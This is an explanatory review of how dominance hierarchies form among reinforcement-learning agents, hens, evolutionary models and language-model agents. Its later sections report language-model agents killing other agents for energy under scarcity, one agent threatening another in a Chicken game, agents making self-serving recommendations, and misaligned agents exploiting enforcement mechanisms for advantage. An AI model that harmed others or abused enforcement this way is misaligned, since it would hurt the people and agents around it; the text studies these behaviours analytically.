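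A newcomer takes over the number of the agent it replaces. If trained agent 2 yielded to agent 5, it keeps yielding to whichever agent now has the number 5. Rank therefore belongs to the number rather than the agent, much as authority can belong to an office. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) draws a similar distinction for people: hierarchies can grow out of personal relationships, but those based on conventions and norms also apply to strangers.

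It would not be surprising if newcomers learned their places relative to the trained agents, since those agents treat each number in a fixed way. Rachum and colleagues therefore measured only the relationships between newcomers. Transmission fidelity is the share of newcomer pairs in which the same number is dominant as in the original group:

fidelity = newcomer pairs with the original direction / all newcomer pairs.

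The number of trained agents stops at four because a single newcomer would have no other newcomer to form a pair with.

With two trained agents and four newcomers, the median fidelity was 80%. Four newcomers form six pairs, so no single group can score exactly 80%, and the median was presumably five pairs out of six (83%), rounded down. If the newcomers had ranked themselves at random, they would have matched 50% of pairs on average, and only one group in six would have matched five or more.

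### How newcomers copy relationships they have never seen

No agent in the mixed group has learned how two newcomers should treat each other. The original agents that had learned this are gone, and the remaining trained agents have learned only how to treat each number themselves. The newcomers have to learn this indirectly, from their results against the trained agents.

Suppose the original order was A, B, C, D, E, F from top to bottom, and only B and E remain. The newcomers in the other places then have these experiences:

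| Newcomer's place | B's behaviour towards it | E's behaviour towards it | What pays against B and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yields | yields | escalating against both |
| C | escalates | yields | yielding to B, escalating against E |
| D | escalates | yields | yielding to B, escalating against E |
| F | escalates | escalates | yielding to both |

If each newcomer learned about every opponent separately, these lessons would not affect meetings between newcomers, and chance would decide which of each pair dominates. If the newcomers generalise across opponents, the new A becomes more aggressive towards everyone and the new F becomes less aggressive. A then has an advantage when they first meet, and learning increases it. C and D have had identical experiences, so chance decides which of them dominates.

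This makes the transmission result the best evidence in Chicken Coop that the networks generalise, though it is indirect. Another explanation still has to be ruled out: if the software gave each new agent the same random starting weights as the agent it replaced, the group might re-create its old ranking without any teaching. The groups with no trained agents are the control for this, because their fidelity should be close to 50% unless something other than teaching preserves the ranking.

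The example also implies a limit on what trained agents can teach, since they can distinguish two newcomers only if at least one trained agent ranked between the two. With K trained agents from random ranks in a linear hierarchy, the chance that none ranked between two given newcomers is 2/(K + 2). If newcomers get every distinguishable pair right and guess the rest, the expected fidelity is 1 − 1/(K + 2).

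| Trained agents | Newcomer pairs | Expected fidelity with perfect generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 67% |
| 2 | 6 | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 1 | 83% |

For two trained agents, the mean is 75%, but about 58% of groups would match at least five of the six pairs, so the median would be five out of six, which agrees with the reported figure. One matching number is modest support, since the newcomers could also pick up traces of how consistently a trained agent escalates. Rachum and colleagues could test the calculation more sharply in their existing runs. If the two trained agents came from the top two ranks, they would treat all four newcomers alike, and fidelity should average only 50%.

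Rachum and colleagues propose passing a hierarchy on in this way through an endless series of groups, with former newcomers acting as the teachers. Each group would still have a hierarchy, but the original ranking would probably fade. With two of the six agents carried over each time, about 90% of the 15 relationships would survive each step under the same assumptions. If errors accumulate independently, about 66% would match the original after five steps and 55% after ten, close to the 50% expected by chance.

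Animals may also work out their rank by transitive inference, which means working out one relationship from two others. *The last (in the pecking order) shall be first* reports that the lowest-ranked female chicks did better at this than other chicks. Newcomers in Chicken Coop cannot do this by watching, because they never see a contest between two other agents.

### Learning an existing convention from sanctions

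*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newcomers in a more complicated setting. A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or similar place where the other agents follow an arbitrary hidden rule, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. Any agent that breaks the rule gets a public red X and a penalty. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule while pursuing its own goals, and then has to complete new tasks without breaking it.

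The best language model, Claude Opus 5, managed this in 55.3% of test episodes on the layout where it had learned the rule. When Li and colleagues told another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule, its success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its difficulty was in discovering the rule. The models learned most from being sanctioned themselves, less from seeing others sanctioned, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol saw 173 moves that contradicted its belief about the rule, but gave up that belief only when its own move was sanctioned.

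Deep Q-networks, which are closer to the agents in Chicken Coop, did much worse. Li and colleagues trained a separate network on each rule for a million steps, and the better of two designs succeeded in 12.7% of episodes. It scored 44.4% on rules about where an agent may go and zero on queueing rules, which require tracking others' positions. A pecking order also depends on who else is present, but Chicken Coop simplifies the problem to five opponents and two possible actions. Successful transmission in Chicken Coop therefore does not show that such agents could learn a ranking in a more complex environment.

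The agents in NormGym also don't enforce a convention that they invented, since the designers wrote the rules, the background agents follow scripts, and the environment issues the sanctions. Agents that can use enforcement themselves can abuse it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage over competitors, without being trained or prompted to do so. In Chicken Coop, enforcement and competitive advantage were never separate, since the act that punishes a challenger also wins the resource.

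### When rankings change

Rachum and colleagues saw ranks change at higher learning rates. This may be partly due to generalisation, since a large update after meetings with one opponent could also change how an agent behaves towards others, but they did not test this. The learning rate may also affect the transmission result, because the newcomers learned ten times as fast as the agents in the main experiment. If rankings drift at that rate, the measured fidelity of transmission depends on when training stops.

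Hens also change ranks more than people often assume. In *Coup in the coop*, Grethen, Gómez and Toscano (2023) observed 418 laying hens in three pens of 20 and three of about 120. They recorded who pecked, chased, threatened or avoided whom at 10 to 12 weeks of age, before sexual maturity, and again at 24 weeks. They ranked the birds by Elo rating, a method from chess that adjusts both players' scores after each result.

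Only two pens, both small, had enough recorded encounters at both ages to compare directly. Each had an orderly hierarchy at both ages, but the order changed. The correlation between a hen's early and later rank was 0.12 in one pen and 0.42 in the other, and neither was statistically significant. The average hen moved six places in the first pen and four in the second. Randomly reassigning the ranks of 20 hens would move each hen about 6.7 places on average. In both pens, the top young hen fell to the lowest ranks, and the hens that had been second and third rose to the top.

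Results from the other four pens were similar. In the large groups, only 10 of the 83 hens with the most early wins were among the top tenth at 24 weeks, and 8 were among the bottom tenth. This is hard to reconcile with a simple winner effect that lasts for months. But Grethen and colleagues recorded fewer than four encounters per bird in the large pens at the earlier age, so some early "winners" may just have been lucky in the few fights the observer saw.

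Caretakers reported more comb injuries after the hens moved to new pens at 17 weeks, but the hens had also started to lay eggs. Grethen and colleagues could not tell which of these events mattered more, or whether the early hierarchies had fully settled. Either event could change how well a hen fights or what she fights over. In Chicken Coop, the payoffs stay the same and the agents have no bodies to mature, so any rank changes must come from learning. A closer parallel would be to let a group settle, then change one agent's payoffs and see whether the ranking changes too.

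The hens also show that an unstable ranking can look like no ranking. In one of the two comparable pens, a measure of how reliably higher-ranked hens beat lower-ranked ones was 1.35 at the first age and 1.87 at the second, but only 0.17 when Grethen and colleagues pooled the data from both ages. The same would happen in a simulation if agent A dominated B for the first half of the measurement period and B dominated A for the second half. Their average escalation rates would be equal, so they would have no dominance relationship under the definition.

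### One algorithm and one team

No other team appears to have repeated the group experiments, with PPO or any other algorithm. The original team's 2025 version in a workshop volume makes the same claims and should not count as a second study. The closest thing to a replication with another algorithm is Reddi and Vinnicombe's grid-crossing experiment with two deep Q-networks. Its payoffs enforce the roles in the same way, because the agent that had learned to step aside would cause a collision if it went straight. But with only two agents, each always faces the same opponent, so the experiment involves neither recognition nor a ranking that newcomers could learn.

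The group experiments should be fairly easy to repeat, because the published code, *Chicken Coop*, includes commands for both the noise runs and the transplant runs. Deep Q-networks would be a useful first substitute for PPO, because they could switch abruptly from yielding to escalating when their value estimates for the two actions cross. If hierarchies still formed, lasted and passed to newcomers, the results would be less likely to depend on PPO's limit on how far each update can move a policy.

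## When evolution shapes the reward for aggression

In Chicken Coop, the designers set the reward for escalating against an opponent that yields at 5 points. An animal inherits part of what it finds rewarding, so natural selection can change how attractive an attack is. Biologists have simulated this with individuals that learn from rewards during their lives and pass on to their offspring the traits that govern how they learn.

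Olof Leimar, a zoologist at Stockholm University, published such a model of dominance hierarchies in 2021. Game theorists had traditionally assumed that animals update complete sets of probabilities about their surroundings. Leimar and McNamara think animals in social groups are unlikely to do this, and recommend modelling simpler mechanisms such as learning. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) extended the 2021 model by giving fights specific costs and varying how much rank is worth.

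### One season of contests

Each simulated group has eight competitors of one sex. Each competitor gets a random fighting ability, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its offspring do not inherit it. Over the season, each pair has ten opportunities for a contest. In each round of a contest, each individual chooses to attack or submit. If one attacks and the other submits for several rounds in a row, the attacker becomes dominant. If both submit for several rounds, the contest is a draw.

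After the contests, some individuals die of their injuries, and the survivors share the group's 16 offspring. Part of this total is divided by rank and the rest equally. In one version, the top-ranked individual gets a fifth of the offspring plus an equal share of the rest. If nobody dies, it can expect 4.8 offspring, while each of the others can expect 1.6. In the most unequal version, the top-ranked individual gets all 16.

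The animals live for only one season and their offspring arrive after the contests are over, so they cannot learn from their offspring that attacking was worthwhile. The contests also provide no food or other resource that could serve as a reward. In the model, the learners attack because of an inherited trait, the "perceived reward" v, which an individual receives in every round in which it attacks, even if it is losing.

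In the terms used for the simulated agents, v is an intrinsic reward, and because it is inherited it is also an evolved drive. It rewards attacking rather than high rank, and an individual's decisions don't depend on its rank.

If both individuals attack, they fight, and each perceives a penalty of

e^(−(own ability − opponent's ability) + random variation).

A fight is therefore less rewarding for the weaker individual. The table shows the average reward from one round of fighting for the lowest and highest values of v that evolved in a related study, described below.

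| Own advantage in fighting ability | Average penalty | Reward if v = 0.57 | Reward if v = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.63 | −0.06 | +0.32 |
| 0 | 1.03 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| −0.5 | 1.70 | −1.13 | −0.75 |

Attacking an opponent that submits brings the full v without a penalty. The rewards for two equal individuals therefore have the structure of the game of Chicken. A clearly stronger individual may find a fight rewarding in itself.

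Fights also cause damage. Each round between equals adds one unit, and a round against a stronger opponent adds more. The individual does not perceive damage as a reward or penalty, but each unit lowers its fighting ability by 0.02 and slightly reduces its chance of surviving to reproduce. After 25 rounds against equals, an individual has lost 0.5 in fighting ability, or one standard deviation, but its risk of dying is only about 1%.

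### Choosing and learning

An individual's tendency to attack has three parts:

attack preference = f × general habit + (1 − f) × habit towards this opponent + s × observed advantage.

The observed advantage is a noisy impression of how much stronger the individual is than its opponent. About half of the variation in these impressions comes from real differences in ability. The trait s determines how much weight the impression gets. The preference then gives a probability of attacking:

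1 / (1 + e^(−attack preference)).

The trait f is the degree of generalisation. At f = 0 an individual learns about each opponent separately, and at f = 1 it distinguishes them only by apparent strength. The corresponding fraction in the earlier extension of the learning rule for Chicken was an invented number, whereas f is inherited and can evolve.

The individuals learn by a method called actor-critic learning. As McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, explain, a learner of this kind keeps a preference between its actions and an estimate of the reward to expect, and it adjusts both according to the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got. In the standard form of the method, the preference for attacking changes after an attack by

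learning rate × (reward − expected reward) × (1 − probability of attacking).

The last factor makes a strong habit slow to change at first. An individual that attacks 99% of the time adjusts its preference only slightly after each bad fight, but the adjustments grow as the habit weakens.

The table shows an individual's chance of attacking in the next round after it fights an opponent whose ability is 0.5 higher. The trait values are those that evolved in a companion study, *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022). The calculation uses the standard learning rule and leaves out random variation.

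| Rounds fought | Chance that the weaker individual attacks next |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% |
| 1 | 98.0% |
| 2 | 96.0% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 2% |

The weaker individual seems almost unaffected by the first two rounds, then abruptly gives up. By the same calculation, two equal fighters would fight for nearly 30 rounds, because each round is only slightly worse than they expected. Random variation in their impressions and penalties would then decide which gave up first.

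### The reward that evolves

The inherited traits include v, f, the learning rates and the initial preference for attacking. Mutations change these traits slightly, and individuals with more offspring pass their versions on more often. In the companion study, Leimar and Bshary simulated 500 groups of eight under six conditions and reported the values at which the traits settled.

The conditions differed in the scale of competition and the effect of injuries. Under local competition, a group produces the same number of offspring whatever happens within it, so a dominant individual gains whatever its subordinates lose. Under global competition, an individual's success depends on the resources it acquires, and it gains little by depriving others. In half of the conditions, injuries made an individual a worse parent.

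| Competition | Injuries reduce parenting ability | Perceived reward of attacking (v) | Generalisation (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | no | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Half local | no | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Local | no | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Global | yes | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Half local | yes | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Local | yes | 0.94 | 0.25 |

The perceived reward was higher where rank was worth more and lower where injuries did more harm. The effect of injuries on parenting lowered v by 0.25 under global competition but by only 0.01 under local competition, where the prize was largest. Agents fought about ten times as much under local competition when injuries did not affect parenting as under global competition when they did.

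Even the highest v was below the average penalty for fighting an equal, which is about 1.03. If submitting brings neither reward nor penalty, an individual would need an advantage of about 0.08 in fighting ability to find a fight rewarding when v is 0.95. Given how abilities vary, it would have that advantage in about 45% of random pairings. When v is 0.57, it would need an advantage of about 0.59, which it would have in about 20% of pairings. Selection therefore produced individuals that find attacking rewarding when the opponent is weak or gives way, not individuals that enjoy fighting in general.

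The initial preference for attacking evolved to be so high that a newcomer facing an opponent that seems equally strong would attack in 98.4% to 99.6% of first rounds, depending on the condition. Leimar and Bshary's individuals start out attacking almost everyone and learn when to stop, whereas the agents in Chicken Coop start out choosing more or less at random. Both v and this initial preference are inherited sources of aggression, and they evolved together with the learning rates, so the results do not show how much aggression v alone accounts for.

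### Rank, strength and opting out

In their study of reproductive skew, Leimar and Bshary simulated 2,000 groups of eight, each with eight individuals of the other sex. They varied the share of offspring that depended on rank (20%, 50% or 100%) and how strongly the top ranks monopolised that share, which gave 12 cases. They simulated each case for at least 100 stretches of 5,000 generations.

Dominance hierarchies formed in all 12 cases. The great majority of pairs settled their relationship in their first contest, and most fighting and injury happened early in the season. After that, one individual attacked and the other submitted without a fight.

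In Chicken Coop, the agents' ranks were close to random. Here they mostly reflected strength, because a weaker individual perceives larger penalties and gives up sooner. The average correlation between rank and fighting ability was 0.85 to 0.89 in most cases, but it fell to 0.75 to 0.80 when only the top-ranked individual got any contested offspring, because the order among the others then mattered little.

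Individuals in the middle of the hierarchy fought the most rounds, but those at the bottom often suffered the most damage. They tended to be weak, so each round hurt them more, and their injuries made the next fight worse. Leimar and Bshary warn that this damage can accelerate into a "cost explosion", which weak individuals can avoid by fighting less.

To measure winner and loser effects, Leimar and Bshary matched each survivor with a new opponent of equal ability and no contest experience. The survivor had recovered from its injuries but remembered what it had learned. Top-ranked individuals won more than half of these contests, a winner effect. Low-ranked individuals lost more than half, and this loser effect was considerably stronger. The high initial preference for attacking may explain part of the difference, because an individual that already attacks 99% of the time can hardly become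 more likely to attack after a win.

Loser effects were strongest when the top-ranked individual took all the contested offspring but most offspring were uncontested. An individual that gave up early could still expect 1.6 offspring in the version described above, and it avoided injuries in contests it would probably have lost. Leimar and Bshary call this opting out. When the share of contested offspring increased steadily with rank, moving up even one place brought more offspring, so low-ranked individuals kept competing and loser effects were weaker.

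This gives an evolutionary reason for an effect that Dugatkin and others had assumed in their models. It also predicts that loser effects should be stronger in species where one individual monopolises the contested matings and the others have another way to reproduce. Testing this would need data on the lifetime reproduction of low-ranked animals, and Leimar and Bshary say field studies have too little information about these animals.

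In Leimar's 2021 model, strong generalisation can be a drawback because very strong winner and loser effects can slow the formation of a hierarchy or even prevent it, particularly in larger groups. Where individuals benefit from opting out of contests, the lower ranks may therefore stay poorly defined while the strongest individuals still establish an order at the top.

### When fighting costs nothing

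When Leimar and Bshary removed the loss of fighting ability without letting the traits evolve again, most ranks fought somewhat more. They also let the traits evolve with death as the only harm from fighting, and made death five times as likely per unit of damage. Fighting increased overall, and mortality was probably higher than field biologists usually observe. They conclude that loss of condition may be an important reason why animals rarely die while forming hierarchies, even when rank is very valuable.

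When Leimar and Bshary removed both costs, hierarchies did not form. Individuals kept fighting, and fighting ability was no longer related to number of offspring. The paper does not show the data for this result, but game theory predicts it. An individual risks nothing by refusing to submit, but gives up its chance of a good rank if it submits. If everyone refuses, the model assigns ranks at random, so each individual can still expect an average share.

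The model's learning rule includes a penalty for fights, separate from the damage they cause. Even if that penalty stayed in place, it could not preserve the hierarchy for long, because individuals that inherited a higher v or a stronger initial habit of attacking would keep fighting despite it. Subordination is stable in the model only because fights actually reduce survival or later success.

As in Chicken Coop, the hierarchy depends on a large enough penalty for clashing. A reward for aggression, whether inherited or programmed, can lead agents to fight, but it can't make them give way to one another on its own.

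### Why selection can favour overvaluing a prize

In Leimar and Bshary's models the individuals get no resource during contests, so only v makes attacking rewarding. Selection can also distort an existing reward. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (McNamara, Houston and Leimar, 2021) studies groups in which individuals repeatedly play hawk-dove for a resource worth 2, with a penalty of 4 for losing a fight. If both play dove, chance decides who gets the resource. The individuals learn which action gives the higher payoff but cannot recognise their opponents.

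In a group of ten, learning from the true payoffs leads about five individuals to play hawk and five to play dove. The hawks earn an average of 0.67 per round and the doves 0.44. No individual can gain by switching alone. For example, a dove that became a hawk would earn only 0.33. So unequal roles appear without any evolved bias, as they do in Chicken Coop.

But one individual can exploit a population of such learners by always playing hawk, whatever the immediate payoff. Suppose the other nine keep adjusting until hawk and dove earn them the same reward. Because the constant hawk makes playing hawk less rewarding for them, they learn to yield more often and end up playing hawk about 44% of the time. The constant hawk then earns about 0.69 per round, and the others earn 0.5.

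McNamara and colleagues let individuals inherit a tendency to overvalue the resource, while the penalty for losing a fight stayed the same. A biased individual plays hawk more often, so it gains in the same way as the stubborn hawk. In simulated populations of 15,000, individuals in small groups evolved to overvalue the resource considerably. The evolved bias was close to zero in groups of 50, where one individual has little influence on what the others learn. By the calculation above, a stubborn hawk in a group of 50 earns only 0.53, compared with 0.5 for the others.

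Once everyone had the bias, there was more fighting and the average payoff fell. Hawks no longer earned more than doves, and most individuals would have earned slightly more in the short run by playing dove. But an individual that played dove more often would have taught the others to play hawk against it, so the bias was still useful to each individual even though it left the population worse off.

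### Inherited differences between individuals

An evolved bias can differ between individuals. McNamara and colleagues (2024) found that selection could push the average bias towards a certain level but then favour individuals that differed from it in either direction. When other group members are learning, an individual with an extreme habit pushes them towards the opposite action and benefits.

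The effect was clear in a game in which some animals search for food and others scrounge from them. In simulations with asexual reproduction, the population split into types. When the bias affected the value of food, some individuals overvalued scrounged food, others overvalued food they had found themselves, and a third type had little bias and learned from its circumstances. With sexual reproduction, the method of inheritance kept the population in a single cluster around the average.

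In hawk-dove, however, selection for different valuations was very weak. It became stronger when fighting ability could evolve and was linked to a matching tendency to attack or yield. Under these conditions, one simulation produced a distinct group of poor fighters that quickly learned not to play hawk. They had advantages outside the contests that made up for their weakness.

These results suggest that lasting differences in aggressiveness within animal groups are partly inherited and partly learned. They do not suggest that each rank needs its own genes, because individuals with little bias in the food game could learn either role, depending on chance and the rest of their group.

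### The same behaviour from different rewards

An agent in Chicken Coop and an individual in Leimar and Bshary's models learn from rewards with the same pattern. The learning algorithm receives only the reward values, so a subordinate learns to yield to a dominant that keeps attacking whether a programmer or thousands of generations of selection set those values. An observer who saw only the attacks and retreats could not tell which had set them.

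Removing the prize would reveal the difference. If Chicken Coop's designers set the 5 points for winning to zero, agents would earn nothing by escalating against an opponent that yields, and they should eventually escalate less. Individuals with an inherited v would still receive it whenever they attacked. This test would not identify every evolved bias, though. The animals in the 2021 study by McNamara and colleagues overvalue the resource itself, so they too would have no reason to fight if the resource were worth nothing.

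Animals in Leimar and Bshary's model need an inherited reward for attacking because the model assumes that rank benefits them only through offspring produced after the last contest. The results therefore do not show that every animal needs such a reward. Leimar and Bshary suggest that the model could also apply to females competing for places to feed. A dominant female might then get food soon after winning and learn from it directly, as the agents in Gathering learned to use the beam. No run of the model included a food reward, so it does not show whether v would still evolve if animals could learn from food instead. McNamara and colleagues' results suggest that some bias might evolve anyway in small groups.

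### Is dominance a basic emotion?

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp identified seven basic emotional systems in mammals, which he called seeking, lust, care, play, anger, fear and sadness. Some researchers have asked whether dominance should be an eighth, but psychologists in Panksepp's tradition argue that it is learned. On their account, a young animal discovers that anger helps it get and keep what it is seeking, and having little concern for others makes this easier. This is close to what reinforcement-learning researchers call instrumental aggression.

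Questionnaires offer some support, since people who say they like winning and being in charge also tend to report more anger and somewhat less care. But these correlations cannot show whether dominance is learned. Another argument is that dominance appears early. In John Paul Scott's studies of dogs, puppies began to take control of a bone at five weeks, months before sexual maturity. This is good evidence that dominance does not depend on adult hormones, but it does little to show whether dominance is learned or inherited, because an inherited drive can also appear early.

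The evidence for learning is better in young rhesus monkeys, which learn their rank from their mothers' position. But they learn whom to yield to, and they might still be born liking to get their way.

Altschul (2024), in *Whither dominance*, writes that dominance is a personality trait in virtually all primate species and one of the most prominent in great apes, whereas psychologists usually treat it in humans as part of extraversion. Such a widespread trait probably has an inherited basis. However, Altschul describes it as reflecting how good an individual is at rising in a hierarchy. An animal may be good at this because it is strong, bold or quick to learn, without wanting rank for its own sake.

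Leimar and Bshary's models combine parts of both views. Individuals inherit a reward for attacking, v, but learn their relationships with particular opponents, and the ranking follows from those relationships. The inherited reward does not match anger very well, because v makes attacking more attractive, whereas animals will switch off brain stimulation that produces anger if they can.

Experiments on fruit flies suggest that reward and punishment signals affect real fights in roughly the way the models assume. *Neural circuits regulating social dominance implement a strategy predicted by evolutionary game theory*, a 2026 preprint, reports that activating dopamine neurons that signal reward made male flies more likely to win. Activating a circuit associated with learning from unpleasant experiences made them give up quickly, and silencing it disrupted the onset of defeat. The reward neurons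 could correspond to v and the other circuit to the fighting penalty. But the experimenters activated the neurons artificially, so the result does not show that attacking normally activates them, or that flies inherit this response rather than acquire it by winning.

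## Aggression and rank among language-model agents

The individuals in Leimar and Bshary's models inherit a reward for attacking. Agents that run on large language models also enter a simulation with tendencies they did not acquire there. Developers trained these neural networks to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing, then tuned them to be helpful and avoid harm. By contrast, the agents in Gathering and Chicken Coop started from random networks and learned only from rewards in the game.

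In most experiments with language-model agents, the model does not learn during the simulation. At each step a program sends it a prompt, a written description of the agent's situation, and the model replies with text that names an action. An agent can change its behaviour only because the prompt includes notes or records from earlier steps. The program may subtract energy or add points, but this does not change the model. Instrumental aggression therefore cannot develop during these runs. An agent that attacks to get food has either worked out from the prompt that attacking would help or already had the habit before the simulation began.

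### The Sugarscape-style study

Sugarscape is a classic 1996 simulation in which agents with simple fixed rules compete for resources on a grid. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami put language models into a similar world on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce. Each energy source provides 50 units. An agent can give energy to others nearby, or kill one of them and take its energy. It dies when its energy runs out. It keeps notes from its last three steps. The prompt lists these rules but sets no goal, not even staying alive.

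In runs of 1,000 steps with food on the map and at most 60 agents, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked. GPT-4o agents attacked occasionally and shared often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked more when they shared less. GPT-4.1-mini agents reproduced often and shared little.

Masumori and Ikegami then tested extreme scarcity by placing two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows the percentage of trials with an attack or with sharing.

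| Model | Attack | Sharing | Attack, "game" prompt | Sharing, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every figure is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per cell. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, but in only one of six when the prompt mentioned a game. If mentioning a game had no effect, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would still occur about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and only GPT-4o attacked in more than 80% of trials.

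Without food, an agent that stays still dies after about 20 steps, and one that kills the other agent dies at most 20 steps later. All eight models faced these payoffs, so payoffs alone cannot explain why their attack rates ranged from 0 to 83%.

A single survival instinct doesn't explain the pattern well either. In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure that lay beyond a deadly poison zone. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which never attacked and usually shared, obeyed in only a third of trials, although it always obeyed when the path was safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked in half of its trials, walked into the poison every time. If one instinct produced both the attacks and the avoidance of poison, the models that attacked to live longer should also have avoided the poison.

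OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since superseded all eight models, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with models from 2026. *The Energy Society* (2026) studies a related kind of scarcity, in which each piece of text an agent produces uses up part of its budget, and the agent stops operating when the budget runs out. In the competitive version, agents sometimes made self-serving recommendations to one another.

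### Hunger without more fighting

Scarcity made the learning agents in Gathering more aggressive. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, found no such increase among 16 agents that all ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents gathered food on a 9-by-9 grid and could trade with or attack one another, and attackers with higher strength scores did more damage. The prompt gave no advice about strategy. To make food scarcer, Pasichnyk kept the supply constant and raised the amount each agent used up per turn.

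| Food used per turn | Attacks | Turns played | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 76 and 85 | 60 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 63 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 61 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 39 | 58 | 1 |
| 7 | 19 | 20 | 1 |

The number of attacks fell mainly because hungry agents died before they could do much. Attacks also did not become a larger share of all actions, making up about 9% at the highest food cost and 12 or 13% at the lowest. Most levels had only one run, so small differences mean little.

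In a further run, agents could also reproduce, and none attacked in 40 turns. Pasichnyk concludes that competition for mates eliminates aggression. Agents needed the same 2 units of food as the other agents, which had attacked 76 and 85 times, so hunger cannot account for the difference. But this run also had a smaller grid, a newer version of the software, messages between agents, and separate roles for agents that proposed reproduction and those that accepted or refused. Any of these could have changed what the model treated as appropriate behaviour. Repeating the run with the same roles and messages but no reproduction would narrow down the cause.

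### Rank and yielding

Neither of these studies counted who attacked and who gave way within each pair, so neither can show a dominance hierarchy. No published experiment appears to have had a group of language-model agents play Chicken repeatedly and measured whether a stable ranking formed. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) notes that existing simulations mostly cover short-term coordination or exchanges between two agents, and that the long-run growth of authority remains little studied.

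The closest experiment is in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), where three language-model players play several rounds of Chicken in pairs and can talk between rounds. If both players in a pair yield, each gets 6 points. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the one that goes straight gets 7. In a published transcript, Player 1 had 40 points after three rounds and the others had 28 each. These scores fit one round in which everyone yielded and two in which only Player 1 went straight. Player 0 then threatened that it and Player 2 would both go straight against Player 1 unless Player 1 committed to yielding.

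The subordinates in Chicken Coop had no way to make a joint threat, which could stop a ranking from forming or reverse it. One transcript can't show how often either happens, and the study was not designed to measure rank.

Contests in other studies end too early for any relationship to develop. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which two or three agents chose each round between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first round, before either agent had seen the other act. The payoffs also formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, so, as in Gathering, no agent had a reason to become subordinate. In a resource game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), an attack can permanently eliminate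 its victim.

One-shot games have the same limitation. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 379 Chicken scenarios about AI risks, each played once. On average, the models reached an outcome with the highest combined payoff 77% of the time, from 36% for Qwen3 8B to 92% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The score doesn't show who yielded, because in many scenarios the combined payoff was the same whether one player yielded or both did.

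Cooperative tasks don't seem to produce fixed ranks. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), groups of 4 to 64 agents organised their own work and invented new roles for each task without settling into positions. Even the largest groups formed no more than about two layers of management. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) is closer to a contest, because its agents share a bar with limited room. Some agents stayed outside until the end, which resembles yielding, but there were no fights, just as there were none in Garbus and Pollack's Trading Game.

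### Ranks written into the prompt

Agents readily act out a rank the experimenter gives them. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the rules of a shared-resource game make one agent a boss or a king. Across 120 simulations with six models, bosses consistently took more than their subordinates. Kings had no harvest limit, and with some models they took so much in the early rounds that the resource collapsed.

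Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested how a status label that carries no power affects a model's ratings. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rated the same film review, saw each other's rating and could then revise their own. When the prompt described one copy as a senior expert and the other as a junior trainee, the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. When both had the same moderate status, the rates were 44% and 42.5%.

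This is deference to supposed expertise, which is closer to prestige than to dominance, since neither copy could harm the other. The near-equality without labels is also weaker evidence against spontaneous ranking than it looks, because every trial used fresh copies with no memory of earlier trials. Even if each pair had split into a leader and a follower, either copy would have led about half the time, and the average over 500 trials would still have been nearly equal. In Chicken Coop, too, an average over all 300 groups would hide the ranking inside each one. Testing for a split would require the same two copies to meet repeatedly, with a record of what happened.

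### Hierarchy among agents with fixed rules

Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, did find lasting hierarchies, but their agents use no language model and do not learn. They follow fixed rules for finding food, travelling to villages and reproducing. Each has an ability score, usually around 100, which stays the same for life. Agents gather food in threes, and one of the three becomes the speaker, with a probability proportional to

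e^(β × ability).

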